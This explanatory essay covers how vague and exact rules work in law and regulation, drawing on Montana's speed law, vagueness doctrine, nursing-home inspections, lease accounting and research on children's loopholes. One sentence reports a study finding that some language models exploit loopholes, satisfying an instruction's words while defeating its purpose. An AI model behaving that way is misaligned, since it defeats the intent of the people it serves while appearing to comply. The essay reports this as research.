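A driver who is unsure what a vague speed limit allows can slow down to be safe, but an officer who sees him pass must either stop him or let him go, so she has to interpret the rule. Another officer may interpret it differently. Drivers who learn of this then complain that they are treated differently for the same conduct, and some go to court. Eventually judges, legislators or an agency may replace the vague words with narrower ones. Montana's speed law went through all of these steps between 1995 and 1999.

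### Eighty-five miles an hour in Montana

According to KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*, Montana had a "reasonable and prudent" speed law from 1955 until the national limit of 55 mph took effect in 1974, and went back to it in 1995. The actual wording, in the Montana Legislature's *Speed restrictions* (1997), was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". Drivers had to take into account the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the highway's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead.

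On a Sunday morning in March 1996, Officer Kenneth Breidenbach followed Rudy Stanko for about eight miles at a steady 85 mph (137 km/h). Stanko was driving a nearly new sports car in daylight on a dry road with hardly any traffic. But the road was narrow, with hills, curves, occasional frost heaves and no shoulders. Two juries convicted him, and he appealed. The Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) records what each side could say about the permitted speed:

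| | Was 85 mph lawful there? | What was the highest lawful speed? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer Breidenbach | No, it was unsafe | Gave no figure |
| Stanko | Yes, he could have avoided any collision | Gave no figure |
| Montana's Attorney General | No | "I cannot give you a number" |
| Four justices (majority) | Not clearly prohibited | The average motorist "would have no idea" |
| Two dissenting justices | No, clearly prohibited | Gave no figure |

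One judge asked the Attorney General to imagine a new car with good brakes on a dry road, on a clear day with light traffic, and to name a speed that was certainly legal. He replied that it would depend on the place and ultimately on an officer's discretion. Montana had about 190 officers on the road and no specific guidelines on what speed was illegal. If each officer had a private limit for Stanko's road, and these limits were spread evenly from 70 to 100 mph, only half of the officers would have ticketed him for driving at 85.

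The majority thought that a reasonable speed depended on sight distances and stopping distances, which highway engineers normally calculate. The officer had followed Stanko at 249 to 374 feet without losing sight of him, so the court used these distances as a minimum for how far Stanko could see. By a rough calculation, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7, can stop within 249 feet from about 53 mph and within 374 feet from about 68 mph. At 85 mph, Stanko would have needed about 530 feet. He may have been able to see that far in most places, but probably not at the top of every hill.

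The officer may therefore have been right that 85 was too fast. The majority's main objection was that an ordinary driver could not have worked this out from the statute. Chief Justice Turnage, the third dissenter, replied that other drivers had apparently understood the law for 43 years. However, for about half of that time they also had a numerical national limit to follow.

The majority held that Montana could not punish people for speed alone without telling them what speed was illegal, but could still punish reckless or careless driving. A week later, the Montana Supreme Court (1998) reversed another driver's conviction without deciding whether the law was vague in his case. When judges declare a law void on its face, everyone charged under it benefits, including people whose conduct hardly anyone would defend.

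The Montana Legislature adopted numerical limits the following year. A later version of its *Speed restrictions* statute allows 70 mph by day and 65 by night on ordinary highways outside towns. It also still requires drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed within those limits, so a driver who can rely on the number on a clear day has to use his judgement in fog.

Even exact rules leave officials some discretion. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) gives the example of police who ignore speeds up to about 65 where the limit is 60, unless the driver is contemptuous or the officers want a reason to check something else. *Do Checklists Make a Difference*, a study of health-code inspections, notes that differences in strictness between inspectors are well documented.

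### Fair warning and arbitrary enforcement

The Montana court relied on its own state's constitution but took much of its reasoning from the US Supreme Court. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, a criminal law violates the constitutional guarantee of due process if ordinary people can't understand what it prohibits or if it encourages arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court considers the enforcement ground more important. Legislatures have to give the police at least minimal guidelines.

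In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Florida vagrancy ordinance for vagueness. The ordinance made criminals of "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people who strolled around without a lawful purpose. The Court objected that someone out for a walk at night could not know he was committing a crime, and that the police could arrest almost anyone they disliked.

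*Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) concerned a law that required people stopped by the police to provide "credible and reliable" identification. The officer who looked at a document decided whether it was credible. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the law might have survived if it had listed the acceptable documents. Such a list would probably have left out some trustworthy documents.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that imposed longer sentences on people with certain previous convictions, including convictions for "conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury to others. Judges had to imagine the ordinary form of the earlier crime, such as fleeing from the police in a car, and decide whether it was risky enough, regardless of what the defendant had actually done. The Court struck down the clause as hopelessly indeterminate, even though some crimes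 clearly qualified. In Hart's terms, a law can have a core of settled meaning and still be void because its penumbra of unclear cases is too large. The Court later struck down two similar clauses in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) and *United States v. Davis* (2019).

Courts more often ask only whether a law was too vague for the particular defendant. One court found a ban on substances "substantially similar" to illegal drugs too vague in a case where scientists disagreed about the chemistry. Another reached the same conclusion about a ban on sexual conduct with anyone under 13, because the law let officials choose which child to punish when both were under 13. Prosecutors in that case had charged only one of the two children. The law was too vague for that defendant even though "under 13" is hardly vague in the philosophers' sense.

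Most vague laws survive these challenges. Courts presume that statutes are valid, and they don't strike one down just because marginal cases are difficult. The Supreme Court has also said that it is not unfair to require people who deliberately come close to breaking a law to take the risk that they will break it. A legislature can make a law easier to defend by requiring proof that the defendant knew, or should have known, that his conduct was unlawful.

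When possible, courts are supposed to interpret a vague law narrowly instead of striking it down. This keeps the clear part of the law in force, but a reader has to find the court's decision to learn what the words cover.

### Who is an "unlawful user"?

A federal law forbids any "unlawful user" of a controlled substance to possess a gun. It doesn't specify how much a person must use, or how recently. In 2022, federal agents searched Ali Hemani's family home in Texas, where he kept a gun. He told them he used marijuana about every other day. The government prosecuted him under this law, and he faced up to 15 years in prison.

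The law professor Joel Johnson reports in *A Victory for the Defendant in United States v. Hemani* that vagueness was the first argument in Hemani's brief to the Supreme Court. At the hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that the government, which enforces the law, kept changing its definition of a drug user. It had once counted anyone who had used a drug in the past year, then required a pattern of use, and then argued for habitual use.

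In *United States v. Hemani* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the prosecution was unconstitutional, but the decision rests on the right to bear arms and does not rule on vagueness. The government had compared the ban on gun possession by unlawful drug users to early American laws against "habitual drunkards". Gorsuch, writing for seven justices, replied that those laws were aimed at people whose drinking left them unable to manage their affairs, not at everyone who drank regularly.

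Johnson, who had filed a brief supporting Hemani, thinks the Court's unstated objection was to vagueness. He cites Gorsuch's questions about how much marijuana Hemani used, how strong it was and what it did to him. But these questions are weak evidence, because a judge comparing Hemani with a habitual drunkard would need to ask them too.

The decision did not change the words "unlawful user". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Federal Gun Ban Unconstitutional as Applied to Marijuana User* (2026) notes that the government might still prosecute a user if it proves that his drug use makes him dangerous, or that the drug is particularly dangerous. The Court also did not bar prosecutions of addicts or people who are intoxicated while they have a gun. Someone who takes a friend's sleeping pill once a month still can't tell from the law whether he is a "user". Eleven days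 after the ruling, the Court sent another case, *Erik Matthew Harris v. United States* (2026), back to a lower court to reconsider in light of it. Any narrowing will therefore probably come one defendant at a time, unless Congress rewrites the law.

### Thirty-one standards and five hundred rules

John and Valerie Braithwaite, of the Australian National University, compared nursing-home inspections in Australia and the United States. They found evidence against the idea, suggested by these cases, that more exact wording would make enforcement more consistent.

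American nursing-home law became more detailed through disputes about inconsistency. A home that failed a broad standard would complain that a similar home had passed. The industry wanted tighter wording so that inspectors would treat homes equally. Consumer groups wanted it because they thought vague standards were unenforceable, and legislators wanted it to stop inspectors from going easy on bad homes. One broad standard would be split into two narrower ones, and later each of those into three. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards. Reforms that year cut the number to 357, but a 1987 act added many more, and with state rules most inspectors had over a thousand to check.

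In 1987 Australia adopted just 31 standards. They included a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity, and the Braithwaites initially expected inspectors to disagree about them. To find out, they arranged for an independent rater to visit about 50 homes at the same time as the government's inspectors. The rater and the inspectors each graded every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action, without discussing it. This was fairly close to the experiment Diver had proposed, in which agreement among readers measures a rule's transparency. Braithwaite and Braithwaite set their results beside those of earlier American studies:

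| Place | Homes | What the researchers measured | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | About 50 | Same grade for "homelike environment", before discussion | 88% |
| Wisconsin | 20 | Share of all deficiencies that both teams cited | 8% |
| Tennessee | 21 | Share of the first team's citations that the second team repeated | 25% |
| New York and Massachusetts | 13 | Share of all deficiencies that both teams cited | 58% |

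When the researchers added up all 31 Australian grades for each home, the two sets of totals had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect consistency.

These measures are not directly comparable. Suppose two American teams each check 500 rules and find 20 violations, but only 5 violations appear on both lists. By the Tennessee measure, they agree 25% of the time. But both teams also found that the home complied with 465 other rules, so by the Australian measure they agree on 470 of the 500, or 94%. The Braithwaites anticipated part of this objection. For 12 of the 31 Australian standards, fewer than half of the homes complied, and raters agreed about failures as often as they agreed about passes. The high Australian figures therefore don't come mainly from easy passes, but the comparison still exaggerates how often American inspectors disagreed.

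Agreement between raters also depends on when they visit. The Australian raters visited together, while Wisconsin's second team arrived a month after the first on average. In New York and Massachusetts, where both teams visited at the same time, agreement was much higher than in the other American studies. However, Tennessee's second team came only a day after the first and found twice as many violations, although the home had had little time to get worse.

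### Why fewer standards might work better

Day and Klein, in *The Regulation of Nursing Homes*, warn that comparing official rules does not necessarily show how inspectors work. The Braithwaites' explanation comes mostly from watching 103 inspections. No American inspector could keep hundreds of rules in mind, and teams forgot some completely. Inspectors found problems in their own fields, such as nursing or pharmacy. One inspector said his colleagues used 10% of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of the others.

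Inspectors usually noticed a problem first and then looked for a rule that covered it. They could often choose among several rules, with different consequences for the home. A long list of exact rules therefore gave them more discretion, because they could cite the rule that led to the result they wanted.

Detailed instructions on how to collect evidence made this worse, because managers learned what inspectors would count and prepared the paperwork. If inspectors counted how many residents attended activities, staff could wheel in sleeping residents. Inspectors also disobeyed the instructions, sometimes for good reasons. When they were supposed to choose residents at random, some secretly added a person who seemed to be suffering from neglect.

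Australian nursing home inspectors discussed all 31 standards one by one, listed the good and bad points under each, and had to explain their grades to the home's managers. They also asked residents about vague matters such as privacy and comfort. Two inspectors can agree on whether residents like the food even if they may never agree on what food is nice.

An experiment in Wisconsin gives some support to the idea that using fewer criteria makes ratings more reliable. Five two-person teams rated nine homes on only 11 criteria, and their ratings had a reliability coefficient of 0.78. In a later sample of 65 homes, scores on this measure had almost no relation to the number of violations that government inspectors had cited.

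The evidence doesn't show that vagueness itself makes inspectors agree, because the Australian system also had fewer standards, different training and compulsory discussion. In addition, 93% of directors of nursing had taken a course on the standards. Without this training and discussion, the 31 vague standards might have produced as much disagreement as the Braithwaites originally expected. They found that inspectors trained in the same state graded reliably, but suspected serious inconsistency between states. They also acknowledged that the samples were small, that all the studies had design flaws, and that their main hypothesis "may simply not be true".

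Inspectors can also agree because they all miss the same problem. American teams watched staff give out medicines and often found error rates of 10% or more, which the initial Australian visits did not detect. Two Australian inspectors might also both approve a home's system for handling residents' money even though a full audit would reveal fraud.

### Do agencies write vaguely to keep power?

An agency may gain power by writing a vague regulation if it can later decide what the regulation means. In *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), the Supreme Court told judges to accept an agency's interpretation of its own regulation unless it was "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation". American agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and consider public comments before adopting it, but they can issue an interpretation without doing so. Critics argued that *Auer* therefore encouraged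 agencies to write vague rules and fill in the important parts later.

In *The Self-Delegation False Alarm*, Walters analysed the language of economically significant federal rules from 1982 to 2016 to test whether they became vaguer as *Auer* became more important, as its critics' argument implied. He found no measurable increase in vagueness, and by one measure the rules became more specific. In his view, the critics overestimate how far ahead agencies plan and ignore pressures on them to write clearly, such as professional norms and the way courts review new rules.

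This is good evidence that *Auer* did not make the wording of major regulations noticeably vaguer. But agencies may have had other reasons to keep their options open throughout the period, and Walters's test could not detect a motive that stayed constant. An analysis of wording may also miss cases that a rule doesn't address. In one of Walters's examples, the Department of Education issued a rule in 2000 that let schools provide separate toilets for each sex but didn't mention transgender students. The department later interpreted the rule to require schools to treat these students according to their gender identity, and a federal appeals court accepted that reading in 2016. The department had room for this interpretation because the rule left a case out, perhaps unintentionally, and not because it used an especially vague word.

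In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept the *Auer* doctrine, under which courts defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of its own regulations, but limited it to regulations that remain genuinely ambiguous after a judge has tried to interpret them. This limit reduces what an agency can gain from vague wording, whether or not agencies were writing vaguely for that reason.

### What officials can do with the room

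Diver pointed out that vague wording makes compromise easier. Australia's governments, nursing-home owners, professional bodies, unions and consumer groups all accepted the 31 standards, partly because the standards were so broad. Critics called them "motherhood statements". The compromise left the disputes for inspectors to resolve, and it seems to have worked because the groups kept talking to one another. The Braithwaites warn that without such a community, broad standards lead to "unchecked domination" by whoever applies them.

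Officials can also adapt a vague rule to the circumstances, as Montana's police can still do in fog or on ice. An agency that can reinterpret its regulations doesn't have to go through a long public procedure for every small change. But people who relied on the old interpretation may find out about the new one too late.

In *The Rule of Nobody*, as described in a Star Tribune review, Howard argues that officials should have more room for common sense and compassion. According to the review, Australian nursing homes improved once staff and owners could think for themselves instead of following checklists. Howard uses the same Australian reforms as the Braithwaites, so his book is not a separate test of the idea.

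Officials sometimes need discretion to show mercy. In Chicago, the Braithwaites saw an inspector find a man and a woman in adjoining rooms that shared a toilet, which the regulations prohibited. Neither could use the toilet, and moving either one would have been upsetting. The inspector ignored the violation but warned the managers that another inspector might not. Under an Australian standard, leaving them where they were would probably have been the correct decision rather than a personal favour.

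The freedom that vague rules give officials also allowed police in Jacksonville to arrest people for strolling around. This freedom is less dangerous when officials have to give reasons that someone else can check. If an Australian nursing home appealed, a review panel received the inspectors' worksheets, which listed good and bad points under each standard. By contrast, Officer Breidenbach could ticket Stanko for driving at an unreasonable speed without saying what speed would have been reasonable.

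## Obeying the words while defeating the purpose

Once Montana had numerical speed limits, a driver could do 69 mph where the limit was 70 without wondering what an officer would think. This did the law little harm, because the legislature wanted to control speed itself. An exact line causes more trouble when it measures a stand-in for the real concern and people can change the stand-in alone, as a company can easily do by rewriting a contract. The pilot rule used age as a stand-in for accident risk, but pilots cannot change their age.

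A loophole is a reading or an arrangement that satisfies the words of a rule but defeats its evident purpose. In *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991), Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan used the term "creative compliance" for using the law to escape its control without breaking it. They focused particularly on off-balance-sheet finance, where a company borrows in ways that keep the debt out of its published accounts. Unlike fraud, creative compliance does not require concealment. The company can show the auditor its contract as its defence. Heavier fines and more inspections do little to prevent this because the company has not broken the rules.

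Before the Companies Act 1989, a British company had to include another company's debts in its group accounts if it owned more than half of the equity or controlled who sat on the board. The board test was based on the number of directors, not the number of votes they had. A company could therefore own exactly half of another's shares, appoint exactly half of its directors and give those directors extra votes. It then controlled the other company in practice but kept the debts out of its group accounts. The Act based the board test on votes instead and added a broader test of "dominant influence".

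McBarnet and Whelan blamed formalism, by which they meant relying on exact rules and judging transactions by their legal form. An adviser can design a transaction that falls just outside an exact rule. If the regulator then bans that design in equally exact terms, the adviser can use the wording of the ban to design another. The park authority's rule also grew one case at a time, but the case of the man with the broken leg arose by chance, whereas clients in finance pay people to invent hard cases. General rules against avoidance, which let officials look past a transaction's legal form, are meant to end this cycle, though they bring back some uncertainty.

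### A lease at 89%

Suppose a printing company needs a machine that costs 1,000,000 and lasts eight years. If it borrows the money to buy the machine, the debt appears on its balance sheet. If it leases the machine for five years, it may owe nearly as much, but for about four decades American accounting rules often let companies leave that obligation off their balance sheets.

The rules came from a 1976 standard, FAS 13, issued by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that sets American accounting standards. A company had to treat a lease much like a purchase if any one of four things was true:

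- ownership passed to the company at the end;
- the company could buy the asset cheaply at the end;
- the lease ran for at least 75% of the asset's useful life;
- the payments had a present value of at least 90% of the asset's fair value.

Present value is what future payments are worth today, after allowing for interest. At 8% interest, five payments of 1 at the end of each year have a present value of about 3.993. Suppose the company already has debts of 3,000,000 and equity of 2,000,000, and is choosing between two leases that differ only in the rent:

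| | Lease A | Lease B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | 226,000 | 223,000 |
| Present value of the rent | 902,000 | 890,000 |
| Share of the machine's value | 90.2% | 89.0% |
| Debt added to the balance sheet | 902,000 | 0 |
| Ratio of debt to equity | 1.95 | 1.50 |

Cutting the rent by 3,000 a year removes about 900,000 of debt from the accounts. If the company's bank can demand early repayment once the ratio passes 1.75, only Lease A triggers that right. Under either lease, the company uses the same machine for five years and is almost equally committed.

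The owner of the machine gives up about 12,000 in present value under Lease B and will want something in return. The parties could add a charge that depends on how much the company prints, because the 90% test excluded such payments. Or the company could pay an insurer to guarantee the machine's value after five years. The guarantee counted when the owner applied the test but not when the company did. The owner could then record a sale while the company recorded a rental, so neither listed the machine among its equipment.

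The company could also keep Lease A and revise the estimates used in the test. The threshold is exact, but the interest rate and the machine's value are partly matters of judgement. At an interest rate of 9%, the same rent comes to 87.9% of the machine's value. If the original rate stays the same but an appraiser values the machine at 1,015,000, the rent comes to 88.9%.

The number of companies that did this is hard to estimate. In 2005, US Securities and Exchange Commission staff estimated that public companies had about $1.25 trillion in future payments due on off-balance-sheet leases. That total includes ordinary shop and office rentals that nobody designed around the 90% test, so it is an upper limit on the problem, and the true figure is probably much lower.

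The FASB replaced the standard in 2016, and public companies began applying the new one in 2019. Companies now have to put nearly every lease longer than 12 months on the balance sheet, whatever percentage of the asset's value the payments come to. They still sort leases into two types, which affects how the cost appears in their yearly results. One test for sorting them is whether the payments amount to "substantially all" of the asset's value. The FASB's guidance accepts the old 90% threshold as a reasonable reading of that phrase, but the threshold no longer determines whether a lease goes on the balance sheet.

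This reform worked mainly by making the 90% line unimportant. A 12-month line remains, and a company might try to stay under it by signing a one-year lease with options to renew. To prevent this, the standard backs up the exact limit with a vague phrase, counting any renewal period that the company is "reasonably certain" to use. Rent that depends on use still stays mostly out of the reported debt, so a company can still keep debt off its books this way if it accepts a less predictable bill.

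### Stricter thresholds and vaguer ones

Replacing a vague word with a strict number may not restrain people who have been reading the word generously. *The Ability of Professional Standards to Mitigate Aggressive Reporting* (Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson, 1995) reports two experiments on tax practitioners. Some worked under a standard with a vague, verbal threshold for disclosure, and others under a more stringent numerical one. Practitioners under the verbal standard used the room in its wording to justify aggressive positions. Those under the numerical standard could not do that, so they judged the supporting evidence more generously instead, and their decisions were just as aggressive.

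Suppose an adviser thinks a deduction has a 25% chance of surviving a challenge. If the standard requires "reasonable support", he can tell himself that 25% is reasonable. If it requires a one-in-three chance, he may look at the same court decisions again and conclude that the chance is really 35%. He may sincerely believe this, since few people can tell a 25% chance from a 35% chance in a legal dispute.

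The experiments don't show that numbers are useless in general. The adviser estimates the strength of a legal argument himself, whereas a police officer can measure a car's speed without asking the driver. The lease test falls in between, because an outsider can check the rent but has to argue about the interest rate and the appraisal.

In *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced preparers of accounts, such as chief financial officers, to classify a lease. Those who applied a less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively than those who applied a more precise one. Moderate uncertainty plausibly made them more careful, as it did the factory owner. A finance officer with an 89% lease is safe under a 90% test, but under a test of "substantially all" he has to worry that an auditor or a court will disagree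 with him.

That worry depends on who checks the accounts. Jamal and Tan (2010) also studied managers who might keep lease debt off the balance sheet, and found that a vaguer standard improved reporting only when the auditor also cared more about principles than rules. This may help explain why the vague threshold did so little to restrain the tax practitioners. A preparer can interpret a vague standard in his own favor, and will do so unless he expects somebody else to judge the result.

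Experience outside the laboratory suggests that precision changes how people get around a rule. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) collected 515 accounts from 253 auditors describing clients' attempts to manipulate their reported earnings. Managers were more likely to restructure transactions to fit a standard when it was precise, and to rely on favourable judgements when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when a client had structured a transaction around a precise standard, presumably because they had no rule to cite against it. The study could include only attempts that auditors noticed, so it can't show which kind of standard leads to less manipulation overall.

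### What a loophole user has to understand

People learn to use loopholes in childhood. Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’* describes how Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, told his five-year-old to put down a tablet. The child laid it on the table and kept watching videos.

A child who does this on purpose must know what he wants, work out what his father wants, see that the two conflict, and notice that the words allow another reading. If he doesn't realise that his father wants the videos to stop, he is only confused. The four requirements are listed in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025), which draws on research by Ullman's group and found that some language models can also exploit loopholes.

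The child also has to weigh the consequences. Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, proposed that a listener first works out what the speaker means. If complying would suit him badly, he looks for another possible reading that suits him better. Suppose watching the video is worth 5 to the child, the trouble from openly refusing takes away 7, and the trouble from using the loophole takes away 3. Obeying gives him 0, refusing −2 and the loophole 2, so he uses the loophole. If his father never punished refusal, he could refuse and wouldn't need the loophole.

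A later paper from the group, *Loopholes*, supports this account. People in its studies predicted that someone would be most likely to exploit a loophole when their goals conflicted with those of the person making the request and refusing would have bad consequences. They also reported that loopholes are most common between equals or towards someone with more power. In the paper's opening example, from the Russian revolution of 1917, officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses but sat still while the marchers ducked under them. Disobeying an officer was dangerous, and actually stopping the marchers might have led to bloodshed, as a similar standoff had twelve years earlier.

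Bridgers and her colleagues surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children. The parents said that 60% of the children used loopholes or had used them in the past. One child, told not to go outside alone, took the dog. On average, children started using loopholes at about five and a half, used them most at seven and largely stopped at nine. These ages are rough, because parents were relying on memory and could mistake a misunderstanding for a deliberate loophole. Some reported loopholes at age two, which the researchers thought unlikely.

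Children may also get better at hiding that they have defeated a rule's purpose as they grow older. In interviews reported in *Flirting with resistance*, a 13-year-old told to vacuum the living room had cleaned only the parts where people walked most, and a 12-year-old tidied "the spots that are noticeable". Parents who checked only those places would think both boys had obeyed. The American nursing homes that prepared for whatever inspectors would count did much the same.

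Experiments with children fit the parents' account fairly well. *Learning Loopholes* reports four studies with 733 participants. In one, 108 children aged four to nine judged stories such as one about Bo, whose father tells him to get in the tub. Bo either takes a bath, keeps playing with his toys, or climbs into the empty tub and plays there, according to BOLD, a website about children's learning and development. Scientific American reports that four-year-olds expected a child to get into as much trouble for using a loophole as for refusing, while five- to eight-year-olds expected less trouble for the loophole. By age eight, children could reliably invent their own loopholes.

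### How observers judge it

Adults also place loopholes between obedience and defiance. Bridgers and colleagues had 55 adults read stories about children who obeyed, refused or found a loophole, and rate the consequences from 0 to 3. The adults expected a loophole to lead to about 0.65 points less trouble than refusal. They also expected parents to find it funnier than either refusal or obedience, which may partly explain why they expected a lighter punishment.

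This advantage shrinks when the conduct is wrong in itself. In *Skirting the Sacred* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023), 360 adults read stories about other adults. Half read only neutral stories, and half read only moral ones. In a neutral story, Omar's housemate tells him not to bounce balls in the kitchen, so he moves to the living room. In a moral one, a friend tells Finn to put back a package he stole from a porch. Finn puts it back and takes a different package.

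Participants rated how much trouble they expected on a scale from 0 to 10. In neutral stories, loopholes scored 4.3 points above obedience and 1.1 below refusal, about four-fifths of the way from obedience to refusal. In moral stories, they scored 5.1 points above obedience and only 0.25 below refusal, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also did not find the loopholes particularly funny.

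The researchers suspected that people might consider using a loophole in a moral situation worse than openly refusing, because it treats a serious matter as a game. They asked another 150 adults which would bring more trouble. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people picked the loophole about 15% of the time in neutral stories and 32% in moral ones. Even in the moral stories, people usually picked open refusal. A later version of *Skirting the Sacred* adds an experiment with 453 people, in which moral contexts also changed how blameworthy, permissible and offensive people found loopholes.

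It isn't clear why morality makes this difference. Parece and colleagues question the obvious explanation, that nobody can plausibly claim to have misunderstood a moral request, because a claim of misunderstanding is hardly more believable in many neutral cases. A teenager whose mother tells him to put headphones on, and who wears them while the music plays out loud, knows what she meant.

These results apply only loosely to companies, because the participants were predicting reactions among relatives, friends and colleagues. A study by Hannikainen and others (2022), which Parece and her colleagues cite, is more relevant because it concerned laws. Participants blamed people who followed the letter of a law but violated its spirit, but said those people had not broken the law. If the public sees an 89% lease the same way, the company may lose some goodwill but need not fear a penalty.

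Ullman's child also relied on a loose word, and a father can close that loophole by saying "turn it off" the next time. The printing company relies on an exact number, the 90% test. It can't claim to have misunderstood the test and doesn't need to, and the FASB took 40 years to replace it.

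## Appeals to the spirit of a rule and their limits

A father tells his son to put the tablet down, and the boy sets it on the table and keeps watching. The father may answer, "You know what I meant." He is appealing to the spirit of his instruction, the purpose he expects the boy to have understood. Judges and officials make the same appeal when they apply statutes, sometimes to decide a case that the wording leaves open. If a park bans vehicles to protect walkers, the ban probably doesn't cover a child's toy car, even if nobody is sure whether a toy car is a "vehicle". In other cases the wording is clear, and a judge wants the purpose to override it.

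Using a rule's purpose to fill gaps causes little controversy, and *Argumentation and explanation in the law* lists appeals to purpose and to ordinary meaning among the standard forms of legal argument. Using purpose to override clear words is much more disputed. American lawyers call people "textualists" if they would normally apply clear words even when the result serves no evident aim, and "purposivists" if they give the aim more weight. The Congressional Research Service (2018) imagines lawyers who must justify turning away a mother with a minivan full of young footballers. They could rely on the rule's text or on its purpose. The choice matters only when these lead to different answers, and for a minivan they probably lead to the same one.

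### A truck on a pedestal

Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, denied that judges can read a rule's words first and consider its purpose only in doubtful cases. He imagined local patriots wanting to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in Hart's park as a memorial. Other residents think it would be an eyesore and cite the ban on vehicles.

Fuller thought that Hart's idea of a settled core was wrong even about the easy cases. An attendant who turns away a noisy car knows "without thinking" that it must stay out, because the car would defeat the rule's purpose whether that was to preserve quiet or to protect walkers. For Fuller, a case is easy when every plausible purpose leads to the same answer. The truck is a hard case because it makes no noise and doesn't endanger walkers. Fuller also objected that judges usually have to interpret whole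 sentences or pages, and a paragraph has no standard instance.

Schauer points out that the truck would plainly count as a vehicle in ordinary speech, so Fuller was attacking the core itself, not adding another borderline case. But Hart's defenders can reply that people notice a conflict between the rule's text and its purpose only because they already understand that "vehicle" covers the truck. The example therefore supports a claim about what judges should do better than it supports a claim about how words get their meaning.

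Fuller's second example was a statute that imposes a fine of five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was sitting upright and gently snoring while he waited for a delayed train at 3 a.m. The other had settled down with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the other man would be disloyal to the law. He suggested reading "sleep" as, roughly, settling down on a bench or floor for the night, which produces both results. Freeing the passenger is easier to accept because it spares him a pointless penalty, whereas fining the other man punishes him for something the text did not forbid.

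### A murderer's inheritance and a rector's passage

In 1882 Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left Elmer most of the estate but might have been changed. New York's statutes on wills made no exception for murderers. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), Judge Robert Earl, writing for a majority of the state's highest court, admitted that the statutes, read literally, gave Elmer the property, but the court refused to let him have it. Earl argued that the lawmakers would have made an exception if they had thought of the case. His second argument, which doesn't require a guess about what any legislator wanted, was that statutes operate against a background of older legal principles, including one that nobody may profit from his own wrong.

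Judge John Gray dissented, arguing that the legislature had specified how a will could be revoked or altered and had not included a beneficiary's crime. He also argued that a criminal court had already punished Elmer, and that taking away his inheritance would add a penalty that no statute provided. Most American states have since enacted laws that stop killers from inheriting from their victims, which suggests that Earl's result was popular but also that legislatures could deal with the problem.

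*Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892) is the more controversial case. A New York church had hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector. An 1885 statute prohibited helping a foreigner migrate to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The Supreme Court agreed that the contract was within the letter of the statute but held unanimously that it was outside the spirit. Justice David Brewer relied on the statute's title, on the public complaints about cheap unskilled workers that had led to it, and on a Senate committee report. The committee would have preferred to write "manual labor" or "manual service", but it left the bill unchanged to avoid delay, expecting people to read it that way. Brewer also cited many documents to show that Americans were a religious people who would not want to keep out a minister.

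The statute's exemptions are evidence against his reading. They covered professional actors, artists, lecturers and singers, who would not have needed an exemption from a law about manual labour. Congress did not add ministers to the list until 1891, after Warren had arrived. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in 1998 that the judges had also overlooked later Senate debates that pointed towards a broader law, but Carol Chomsky disputed this in 2000. Scholars still disagreed about those debates a century later, so a church deciding whether to hire a rector could hardly have worked out whether the law applied.

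### The case for reading by purpose

Purposivists don't have to defend everything in *Holy Trinity*. Henry Hart (not the Oxford philosopher) and Albert Sacks gave a more careful method in *The Legal Process*, teaching materials they circulated at Harvard in 1958. They advised judges to attribute a purpose to a statute by assuming, unless the contrary was plain, that legislators were "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably". Judges should then choose the reading that best serves this purpose, without giving the words a meaning they won't bear. Under this method, a judge could fairly easily read "labor" as manual work, but would find it much harder to narrow "service of any kind".

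People who appeal to the spirit of a rule have a good argument that nobody can interpret rules without considering their purpose. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined that someone asks him to teach the children a game, then objects when he teaches them to gamble with dice. The objection is fair even if the speaker never thought about dice when making the request. People routinely leave such limits unstated because they expect listeners to supply them, and a legislature that tried to state them all would end up with something like the Prussian code.

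Ignoring a rule's purpose can also produce results that are hard to justify to the person who suffers them. Kleinfeld's *Textual Rules in Criminal Statutes* discusses an American law that set prison sentences by the weight of a "mixture or substance" containing LSD. Dealers usually sell the drug on blotter paper, so judges had to decide whether the paper's weight counted. Judge Frank Easterbrook concluded that it did, because the drug solidifies inside the paper's fibres, and the Supreme Court affirmed his decision in *Chapman v. United States* (1991).

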